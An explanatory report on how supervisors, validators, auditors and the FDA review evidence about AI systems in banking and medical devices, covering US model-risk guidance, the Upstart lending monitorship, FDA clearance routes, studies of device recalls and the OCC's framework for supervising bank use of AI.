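# How regulators and auditors review evidence about AI in regulated sectors

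## Who reviews AI in regulated sectors

In regulated sectors such as banking, insurance and medicine, someone other than the people who build an AI system makes the final decision on whether it is fit for use. Colleagues elsewhere in the firm check the builders' work, and outside auditors and officials with legal powers may check it too. These reviewers look for different things, and they differ even more in what they can force a firm to do. A supervisor is a public authority that oversees firms in a sector and can demand information, criticise and impose sanctions. "Regulator" is a broader term that also covers authorities that write rules and grant approvals.

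### Claims, evidence, criteria and assurance

A review starts from a claim, which is a true-or-false statement about a system or about how a firm manages it. Evidence is the set of concrete facts that back the claim, such as test results or specifications. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether language models can help with reviews of this kind, takes both definitions from a standard notation in safety engineering. The study adds the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assurance case is a structured document that sets out claims, arguments and evidence. A criterion is the requirement that the evidence must meet before a reviewer accepts the claim.

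A bank might use machine learning to decide who gets a personal loan. The model learns from the records of past borrowers and estimates each new applicant's probability of default. The bank might claim that these estimates are accurate for current applicants. The evidence might be a comparison of estimated and actual default rates among last year's borrowers, and the criterion might be a rule in the bank's own policy that the two rates may differ by at most one percentage point. The argument is that next year's applicants will resemble last year's borrowers. A reviewer may well question this, because the bank has no record of how the people it turned down would have repaid.

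A successful review provides assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the claim is true. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for auditors who work inside organisations, defines assurance more narrowly as "independent confirmation and confidence" (IIA, 2020). However, the IIA does not apply the word "independent" strictly, since in the same paper it credits managers with providing valuable assurance about their own operations.

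### The credit model inside the bank

Many firms group the people who deal with risk into three "lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised this scheme in 2020 and changed its name from "Three Lines of Defense" to the "Three Lines Model". At a lender, the first line is the business that makes the loans and manages their risk. The second line is the specialists who support, monitor and challenge the business on risk. The third is internal audit, which answers to the board. All three lines work at the same time, and the IIA accepts that a firm may blend business and risk-control roles.

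For large US banks, the main reference text on models is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers machine-learning models that only score loan applicants.

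The developers, who in this example belong to the lending business, check whether the model does what they built it to do. They test it on borrowers whose records it did not learn from ("out-of-sample" testing) and on borrowers from a different period ("out-of-time" testing). They may also try other assumptions and methods, and assess the quality and relevance of the data. Developers answer to the managers of the business and have no power over anyone else, but they choose the data, method and assumptions. The agencies acknowledge that these choices involve a good deal of subjective judgement, which is one reason for someone else to review them.

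Validators are staff who did not build the model, or consultants whom the bank brings in for the same job. They ask whether the model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies divide the work into parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design of the model, including the choice of data and the quality of the developers' own tests.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, in this case with who defaulted.
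- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change.

Economic theory may offer little help in judging a machine-learning model. The agencies accept that for some models it is more practical to use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score, or to compare the model with others. Validation generally comes before first use. An urgent business need may justify using a model sooner, but sound practice is then to tell the people concerned about its limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

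Validators' power to stop a bad model varies by bank. The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who have the standing to get a model changed. They want these experts to be independent enough to stay objective, but they do not prescribe an organisational structure, and they hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' place in the organisation. Validators commonly answer to a chief risk officer, who is part of management even when he or she also has a direct line to the board. For this reason, the IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever the reporting lines.

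Validators are in a weaker position if the bank bought the model, because the vendor may not share the code, data or method. The agencies still consider it sound practice to understand the model's design and check its results, though a validator without access to those details will presumably rely more on the results.

Internal auditors check whether the bank's way of managing models is rigorous and whether staff follow it, without repeating the validation. An internal auditor might pick the credit model from the bank's inventory, read what the validators recommended, and trace what the developers did about each point. The IIA holds that internal auditors should have "unfettered access" to the people, resources and data they need. The auditors cannot order the developers to fix anything, because that would be a management decision and they would lose their independence by making it. They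 report to the board, which can give the order and also hires and fires the head of internal audit.

The IIA ranks the assurance of internal auditors above that of anyone in the business or in risk control because it considers them independent of management. It offers no record of errors found or missed to support this ranking. Where internal auditors are responsible for an activity, or recently were, the IIA wants a qualified third party to check it instead.

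### The outside auditor and the examiner

An outside auditor is a person or firm, not part of the organisation, that examines evidence against stated criteria and issues a conclusion. A law may require the audit, or the board or managers may want a further opinion. A consultant who validates a model for a bank has a different job, because the consultant is doing part of the bank's own checking.

In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns about Upstart, a US lending platform that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. They said its use of educational data could lead to discrimination, particularly against communities of colour. The two groups and the company agreed to appoint a law firm, Relman Colfax, as independent monitor. Its main task was to determine whether a less discriminatory model could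 be just as accurate. It drew no conclusions about whether Upstart was complying with the law. NAACP LDF (2021), which called the firm an "independent auditor", reported that the first results showed no significant differences in price for any protected group, but statistically significant differences in approval for Black applicants.

By September 2022 the monitor had identified a model that would likely have been a viable alternative, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that the company apply the same methods to its current and later models. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations but rejected a key one, an alternative model proposed by the monitor, because the company thought it would reduce accuracy too much. Upstart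 proposed its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the company's claims about it, and the parties reached an impasse.

Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, disagreed about how close a less discriminatory model had to come in performance. In its final report, of March 2024, Relman Colfax explained that fair lending law required a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative if it reasonably achieved the lender's legitimate business needs. The monitor wanted to allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform, because a small measured loss of accuracy might not be real. The monitor's role came from an agreement between the parties, and it could publish its reports but could not make Upstart adopt the model.

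A public authority can set firmer terms. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had its own plan for Upstart's model that required the company to give notice before making significant changes, supply documentation periodically, test the model for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, and report the test results to the Bureau.

Bank examiners work for a supervisor and have statutory powers. Under federal law (OpenJurist, *12 USC 1820*), an FDIC examiner may examine a bank thoroughly and must report on its condition to the agency in full detail. The same section provides for subpoenas. The bank's charter determines which agency sends the examiner. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, usually alongside a federal agency, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

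Examiners tend to ask first how a bank controls its AI as a whole, and then about the credit model as part of that. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Daily Record, June 2026) described OCC and Federal Reserve examiners asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, and to explain who has the authority to intervene when a system goes wrong.

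If the answers are poor, the examiner usually issues a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to address. An "unsafe or unsound practice" can lead to more serious action. A joint OCC and FDIC rule, in force since 2 November 2026, defines that term. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already caused harm or be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

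The April guidance on models has no such force. The agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. So an examiner who finds a thin validation file on the credit model probably has to connect it with a breach of law or a material financial risk before formally criticizing the bank. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that carries the guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, so national bank examiners have less written material on the subject than they once did. The framework for examiners that the OCC (2026) issued in November covers credit decisions, but the agency intends it mainly for generative AI and agents.

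### Four kinds of outside review

Outside reviews differ in when they happen and what follows a bad result. Where approval is required before use, a product may not go on sale or into service until an authority accepts the evidence for it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews the evidence for many AI systems that analyse medical scans before their makers may market them. The applicant must make the case for approval. According to Yu and colleagues, the developer in safety-critical engineering prepares the assurance case and reviews it first, and the authority then accepts it if it contains no major flaws in reasoning or weaknesses in evidence.

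In an examination during use, the supervisor goes into a firm whose systems are already running and chooses what to look at. An OCC examiner does this, for example, at a national bank whose credit model has been deciding applications for a year. The model normally stays in service during the examination.

An auditor who tests a system against criteria reaches a conclusion about it but does not give permission to use it. Relman Colfax's tests of Upstart's lending model are an imperfect example, because the parties never settled how to apply the most important criterion. What happens after an audit depends on who asked for it and what they agreed beforehand.

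Certification bodies issue certificates, usually for a fixed term, that people who never saw the evidence can take into account. An insurer, for instance, may engage a certification body to check its handling of AI against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The body would be certifying that the insurer's system for managing AI meets the standard, not that its pricing model is accurate.

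The terms overlap in practice. Yu and colleagues call the body that accepts an assurance case a "certification authority", although the body's decision works as an approval. European product law also uses the term "conformity assessment" for the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements.

### What an outsider might add

An outside reviewer depends much more on what the developers wrote down than a validator who can ask them why the data stop in a certain month. Yet the writers of assurance cases sometimes assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. Yu and colleagues, drawing on the work of the safety engineer Tim Kelly, describe reviewers who have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument in the documents. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents,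 and reviewers of such a file may end up checking its presentation more than its substance. The prospect of outside review could make developers spell out assumptions that they would otherwise leave unstated, or it could just lead them to write a longer file.

Outside auditors have fewer financial ties to a firm than its own validators and internal auditors do, but they usually know less about the business. The monitor at Upstart was independent enough to propose a model that the company did not want and to publish the disagreement. The dispute did not settle whether the monitor judged that model's accuracy better than Upstart did.

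## Evidence submitted before use: AI medical devices

Upstart went on lending while its monitor tested the model, but a company that makes AI software to look for signs of heart disease usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence before it can sell the product in the United States. In the EU, the maker of a similar product would usually submit its evidence to a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to review it.

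### Three routes to the US market

The evidence a maker must provide depends mainly on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on sale. Most AI devices fall into class II, the middle of three risk classes, and take the 510(k) route. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Federal law does not require a clinical study for every 510(k) device.

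The predicate device does not have to use AI. About a third of the AI devices cleared through this route descend from devices without AI, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025).

The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA can then set "special controls", which are requirements for every later device of that type, and other makers can use the device as their predicate.

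Premarket approval is the strictest route. It typically applies to class III devices, which pose a substantial risk of injury or illness. The maker must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. Strictly speaking, the FDA "approves" only these devices and "clears" those that take the 510(k) route.

Few AI devices have taken the harder routes to FDA authorization. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reported that, of the 903 devices on the FDA's public list at the end of August 2024, 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

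### The draft guidance of January 2025

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what a maker should put in its file on an AI device, whichever route it takes. The document is a draft, and even a final version would only make recommendations, so a maker could use another approach that satisfied the law. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a work plan for the FDA's device centre, listed finishing the document as a second-tier priority. The agency had still not finished it by October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027.

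An appendix gives the example of a fictional program that screens adults for "Disease X". It analyses ten seconds of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and indicates whether the patient needs further examination.

The file begins with a description of the device. The FDA asks what the device takes in and produces, who will use it and with what training, where it fits into a clinic's work, how much it automates, and which settings users can change. The Disease X program accepts recordings from four models of ECG machine, and the maker has to list them. A hospital that wrote such a program for its own use could omit most of this description, because its staff know which machines they own and who reads the results.

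The maker must also describe the model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. An in-house team with access to the code could work with much less detail.

### Keeping the test data apart

AI developers usually train a model on one part of their data, adjust it on a second part and check the adjustments on a third. Many call some of this work "validation". The FDA asks device makers not to use the word this way, because it counts all three steps as development. It uses "validation" to mean confirming with objective evidence that the device can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use.

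The maker needs test data that the developers have not seen. These should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, because a model can learn a hospital's practices instead of the signs of a disease. For example, if a clinic photographs melanomas with a ruler beside them and harmless moles without one, the model may learn to recognise rulers. It would then do just as well on new photographs from the same clinic. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. In the Disease X example, the training data come from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks, and the test data from 25,000 patients in five health systems.

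Test data also need a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. For Disease X, this is an ultrasound scan of the heart. If the standard is clinicians' opinions, the manufacturer should report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, which of the device's results they could see, and how much they disagreed.

A developer testing a program only for itself still needs to keep the test data separate from the training data to get an accurate result. It could omit the proof that it did so, the names of the sites, the dates of collection and the argument that the patients represent the wider population. A hospital that will use the program only on its own patients might reasonably test it only on them.

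### Performance, subgroups and confidence intervals

The FDA recommends that makers decide on the study protocol and the statistical analysis before they start the study. Otherwise, a team with disappointing results could adjust the model or the analysis until the results improved.

The Disease X program has a sensitivity of 87%, meaning it flags 87% of the people who have the disease. The 95% confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty from studying a limited number of patients, runs from 83% to 89%. If the maker's goal were at least 85%, the 87% figure would meet it, but the lower end of the interval would not. The FDA generally does not accept the single figure alone as the basis for the main analysis.

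The program's specificity is 83%, so it wrongly flags 17% of people without the disease. In the example, one patient in five has Disease X, and 56% of positive results are correct. If one patient in twenty had it, only about 21% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers therefore need to know who was in the study as well as how the program scored.

Reviewers also need to know which data a score came from. In the example's table comparing the program with its predicate, the program's figures are identical to its results on the third part of the development data. From the table alone, a reviewer could not tell whether the figures came from an independent test.

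An average can hide poor results in part of the population. If a program detects a disease in 90% of 900 affected patients recorded on one machine but in only 60% of 100 recorded on another, its overall sensitivity is still 87%. The FDA therefore asks for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment. Unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, that subgroup need not be large enough for its own statistical test, but it should include enough patients for the result to be informative.

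Some programs reject inputs as poor quality, which can make their results look better than they are. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect skin disease, one of which discards more images as low quality. That app will probably score better, because many of the images it discards are good pictures of difficult cases. The agency suggests that makers report how many cases the program rejects and recalculate the results with every rejected case counted as an error.

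For software that helps clinicians read scans, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. A developer testing the software for its own information might measure only the model's accuracy. It might also leave out the written protocol, the confidence intervals and any subgroup it does not expect to serve, but it would then have less reason to trust the result.

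### Users, labels and monitoring

Makers must test a device with users if a mistake in using it could cause serious harm. For other devices, the FDA suggests usability testing where the maker relies on instructions, training or screen design to control a risk. The tests check whether users can find, understand and apply the information they need. For example, a doctor using the Disease X program must understand that a negative result does not rule out the disease in a high-risk patient. Developers who will be the only users could skip such tests, because they already know what the output means. The FDA warns that even explanatory displays can seriously mislead users if the maker has not tested them properly.

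The label should describe the training and test data, the performance overall and in important subgroups, and all known limitations. If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, users may want to know this when the model suggests that form. Small ambiguities also matter. For example, a hospital may record sex at birth under "sex" while the maker's data contain self-reported sex. The Disease X study excluded patients with pacemakers, but the program's indications for use do not mention them, so a reviewer would presumably want the exclusion on the label. An in-house team could do without a label, but colleagues who joined later would still need a record of the limitations.

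The maker also submits a risk assessment and the results of cybersecurity tests, including attempts to break into the system and feed it malformed data. A developer running the program on an isolated computer could probably do less security testing.

An AI device's performance can decline after sale as patients, equipment or clinical habits change. A monitoring plan sets out how the maker will detect this, correct it and tell users. The FDA generally does not require a plan with a 510(k) submission unless monitoring is already a special control for that type of device. It may make monitoring a special control in a De Novo decision or a condition of premarket approval. A maker can ask the FDA to authorise specified future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. A team that works beside its own system every day could leave out the written plan and the procedure for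 telling customers, but it would still need to monitor the system.

A model card is a structured summary of a model. The FDA's example covers the version and date, the intended users, the accuracy with confidence intervals, known failure modes, the sources of data and any patient groups that the data represent poorly. It also has a place for instructions on testing the device locally. Model cards are voluntary, but most FDA decisions require a public summary of the device and the evidence, from which the maker may exclude trade secrets.

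### What the public record shows

Researchers who study the evidence behind AI devices mostly work from summaries of the makers' submissions, because the full submissions are confidential. If a summary mentions no clinical study, the maker may not have done one, or may have left it out of the summary.

Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study in the public record for 505 of the 903 devices (56%). Another 218 (24%) were recorded as having had no such study, and the record was unclear for the other 180 (20%). Only 12 of the 505 studies were known to be randomised, and about half had no stated design. Results were available by sex for 29% of the studies and by age for 23%.

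Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. More than half of the summaries gave no sample size. Among those that did, the median was 300 patients and the range was 5 to 374,160. Only 31 devices had any information on the demographics of the study population. The share of devices with an assessment of performance by demographic group rose from 2.5% of those authorised before 2021 to 19% of those authorised from 2021 onwards, while the share with reported results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

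In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as survival or the ability to function. They found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that a maker did not cite there. They also counted just 12 devices with peer-reviewed publications, whereas Lin and colleagues, who searched by device and maker names, found publications for 272 devices in a smaller set. The low count of devices tested on patient outcomes is more believable, since Lin and colleagues also found only three with such results.

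### Missing studies and recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) report that, among 950 cleared AI devices, those with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Their odds of recall were 2.8 times as high as those of other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. In total, there were 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

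This does not show that clinical validation would have prevented the recalls, because the analysis did not adjust for whether the product included hardware. Lin and colleagues list recalls for hardware faults that no test of an AI model would have found: low battery life, a probe handle that might crack, and lubricating grease that caused marks on brain scans.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did take hardware into account when they modelled the time until recall for the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues used. Products that combined hardware and software had more than four times the recall rate of software alone. In their model, the link between clinical studies and recalls was much weaker than in the raw counts. The last column of the table gives their estimates for a typical imaging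 product with both hardware and software and no reported safety problems.

| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

Ren and colleagues concluded that missing information about clinical studies was associated with a higher risk of recall. They estimated a 39% higher rate, but the credible interval (the range of plausible values) runs from 16% lower to 252% higher. They counted a factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, which is a fairly lenient test. However, the model also adjusted for problems that users and makers had reported. If poor validation leads to such problems, and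 these lead to recalls, the adjustment would hide part of the effect. Only 43 devices were recalled, too few to establish whether missing information is associated with a higher risk.

### Does clearance by comparison let weak evidence through?

Critics of the 510(k) route, including Abulibdeh and colleagues, argue that gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next. Their argument has roughly these steps:

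1. A maker can obtain clearance by showing equivalence to a predicate, without a new clinical study.
2. Many predicates reached the market without good clinical evidence of their own.
3. Comparison with such a predicate cannot supply the evidence that the predicate lacked.
4. Therefore, a device can reach patients even if nobody has shown that it, or any device in the line before it, works well in clinical use.

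The law allows the FDA to clear a device without a clinical study, so a device can be cleared on weak evidence. But the FDA can ask for more evidence during its review, and more than half of AI devices have a clinical study on record.

The claim about predicates is well supported. About a quarter of AI devices have no clinical study on record, and any of them could serve as a predicate for another device. Windecker and colleagues add that FDA rules do not prevent makers from using a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate. But the evidence for a device without a clinical study is not always weak. The FDA accepts laboratory evidence for some devices, and a maker could, for instance, use physical models of known size to test software that measures the size of an organ.

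The third step is most convincing where the maker relies only on the comparison with an older device. Tests of an older device without AI do not show whether a model trained at two hospitals will work at a third. But the Disease X file also compares the program's results with ultrasound scans of real patients, which is evidence about the program regardless of its predicate. A gap in the evidence for a predicate carries over to later devices only if reviewers accept equivalence in place of such a test.

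Lin and colleagues also suggest that small added risks may accumulate over generations of devices. If reviewers accepted a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity as "similar" each time, sensitivity would fall by ten points over five generations. None of the five studies described here followed a line of devices to see whether this happens.

Defenders of the route can reply that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk. Most AI devices are in class II, and many only assist a clinician who makes the decision. Defenders can also argue that large trials for all of them would be expensive and would keep useful products from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a related case about generative AI in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), responding to a discussion paper the FDA (2026) issued in August. The Chamber supported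 judging a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It also warned that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools.

Proportionality is a good reason not to require a randomised trial of every program that sharpens an image, but a weaker reason to accept a diagnostic program without an independent test on patients. That is because makers can often run such a test with existing records, as in the Disease X example. The 510(k) route also handles higher-risk products. All six implanted AI devices in Windecker and colleagues' sample came through it, and their makers later recalled two of them, though six devices are too few to support a general conclusion.

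Defenders also argue that problems will emerge after sale. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and the recalls show that some faults have been found. The FDA accepts that testing before sale may not control every risk, because conditions in hospitals change. Yet it generally does not require a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices, the group for which defenders rely on monitoring. Reports of harm are also a poor way to find missed diagnoses, since a doctor may never learn that the software overlooked a disease.

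Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring a prospective evaluation, which follows patients forward in time, or granting a clearance that lapses if the maker does not supply confirming data. The second option would let a device reach patients early. Special controls are a narrower remedy that already exists. If the FDA requires monitoring when it authorises the first device of a type, every later device of that type must meet the same requirement.

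## What bank and insurance supervisors ask to see

The maker of the Disease X program assembles its FDA file before any clinic buys the program, but a bank examiner usually reviews a credit model after the bank has used it to decide applications for months or years. Most of the evidence is therefore whatever the bank kept while using the model, such as its list of models, validation reports, monitoring figures, customer complaints and the minutes of the committee that allowed an exception.

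### Examining a system in use

Federal law generally requires supervisors to examine each insured bank on site at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and in good condition. At the largest banks, examiners work more or less continuously and choose subjects for closer review.

Examiners typically start a review of lending models by sending the bank a letter requesting documents. They read the documents, pick a few models, and interview the people who built, checked and use them. They may also follow a sample of loan applications from the customer's data to the final decision. They discuss their findings with the bank's managers and then send written conclusions. The bank has to respond to any criticism.

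Examiners can see how the system performed in ordinary use, which an FDA reviewer seldom can before a product goes on sale. Suppose a bank's model predicted that 4% of last year's borrowers would default and 5.4% did, a larger gap than the one percentage point the bank's policy allows. The examiner can ask when the bank noticed, who decided what to do, and whether the bank did it. Dated records of these events are harder to embellish than a report written for a reviewer, but they cover only what the bank thought worth recording, and the examiner reads only some of them.

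A matter requiring attention obliges the bank to draw up a plan, correct the weakness and satisfy the examiners that the correction works. This mainly takes staff time, and there is no fine. For a credit model, the correction might mean rebuilding the model and lending more cautiously in the meantime. If the bank leaves serious criticisms unresolved, the supervisor can lower its rating, which can raise its deposit insurance premium and delay a merger. The agencies can also impose fines and formal orders, and they generally publish the orders.

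Ratings and examination findings are confidential, so researchers cannot count how often examiners criticise AI models or for what reasons, although they have counted the clinical studies behind AI medical devices.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

From 2011 until April 2026, examiners and banks used SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC developed together and the FDIC adopted in 2017. SR 26-2 then replaced it. The Federal Reserve attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The OCC withdrew the model risk booklet in its handbook at the same time.

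| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No asset threshold, though the FDIC adopted it for banks with more than $1 billion | Most relevant above $30 billion |
| Meaning of "model" | Quantitative methods that apply theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods of this kind, and no generative or agentic AI |
| Materiality | Rigour in proportion to a model's complexity, materiality and use | Materiality depends on exposure and purpose; immaterial models may need only identification and monitoring |
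| Conceptual soundness | Design choices consistent with published research and sound industry practice | Interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than theory |
| Outcomes analysis | Comparison with actual outcomes, plus early-warning measures where outcomes take years | Many acceptable forms; results outside the bank's own thresholds may call for changes |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with a review of each model at least once a year | Ongoing, with a frequency that depends on the model, the data and materiality |
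| Documentation | Enough detail for people unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate", with no stated level of detail |

The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion figure if its models are numerous and complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that uses a machine-learning model to lend nationwide through an app would probably qualify. For most smaller banks, the agencies rely on ordinary internal controls. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

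The agencies do not define "complex", but they exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. For example, a rule that rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income is not a model if a manager chose 45% as a round number. If an analyst derived the figure from a statistical study of past defaults, the bank could reasonably treat the same rule as a model, because it would have a theory behind it.

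Materiality combines exposure, which is how much business depends on the model's output, with purpose, which is what the bank uses the output for. The agencies treat it separately from inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and data. A bank should generally oversee a simple scorecard used for half of its mortgages more closely than a neural network that decides which customers receive a marketing email, because the scorecard is more material even though the network may have higher inherent risk. Even an accurate model can be risky if staff misuse it, for example by applying a model built for personal loans to small businesses.

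The agencies also ask banks to consider risk across models. If a bank's credit, fraud and loan-pricing models all take income data from one supplier, an error in that data could affect all three. An examiner who reads the three validation reports separately might miss this.

The newer text differs from the older one largely in using less directive language. In 2011, the agencies wrote that banks "should" do things such as keep an inventory of their models. In 2026, they called an inventory "common industry practice". Examiners can now often say only that most banks do things differently, rather than cite a sentence that the bank has not followed.

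The change to documentation probably matters most to outsiders. The 2011 standard described what a reader unfamiliar with the model needed. The new text mentions continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and correcting faulty models, which are mainly the bank's own reasons for keeping records.

### What examiners can enforce

Like SR 26-2, SR 11-7 was not law. Under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners were already not supposed to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. SR 26-2 puts this principle in its introduction. The agencies can still act on breaches of law and unsafe practices.

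Suppose examiners find three banks without a validation report. The first uses its model to choose marketing emails. The second approves a third of its loans with a model that has underestimated defaults by half, and nobody has checked it. The third uses a model that unlawfully disadvantages loan applicants of one ethnic group. The missing report alone would not justify criticism of any of them. Examiners could probably act against the second bank because of the likely losses, and against the third because it broke the law, even if its loans were profitable.

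### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They said a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Stanley (2026) likewise argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks.

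In a single loan decision, a language model might extract the applicant's income from payslips, and a conventional model might then use that figure to calculate the probability of default. The guidance covers only the conventional model. But it also treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's inherent risk, so a validator who checks the credit model properly would have to ask how often the language model misreads a payslip. A chatbot that only answers customers' questions doesn't supply inputs to a covered model.

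In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned "in the near future" to issue a request for information on model risk in general and on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request invites comments but sets no standard. In September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside the federal guidance on models.

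In June, before the new guidance was issued, US regulators asked banks how they use, limit and monitor advanced models (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*).

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin published on 4 November, sets out a framework for the agency's own examiners. The term "super intelligence" comes from a presidential order. The OCC uses it for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and not for machines that outperform people. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

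The OCC's framework groups sixteen components into six pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars. The last column of the table gives examples of relevant records, most of them taken from the component descriptions in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Pillar | Components | Examples of relevant records |
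|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | What the system may and may not do, who may start it, and which data it may reach |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | An assessment of each use before deployment and after material changes |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Who approves outputs, where data come from, and what permissions an agent has |
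| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | An inventory with named owners, performance thresholds, and reports of incidents |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Tests of stopping the system and continuing without it |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Test results and other evidence that the controls still work |

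The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. An examiner would want to know whether that person really has both. For example, an employee watching an agent complete 500 transactions a minute may have the authority to intervene but no practical chance of stopping a bad one.

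The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a system by what would happen if it failed, how much decision-making the bank has handed over to it, and how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster, other factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, and which other systems depend on the result. As the potential harm grows, the bank may need tighter limits on the system's autonomy and more independent validation.

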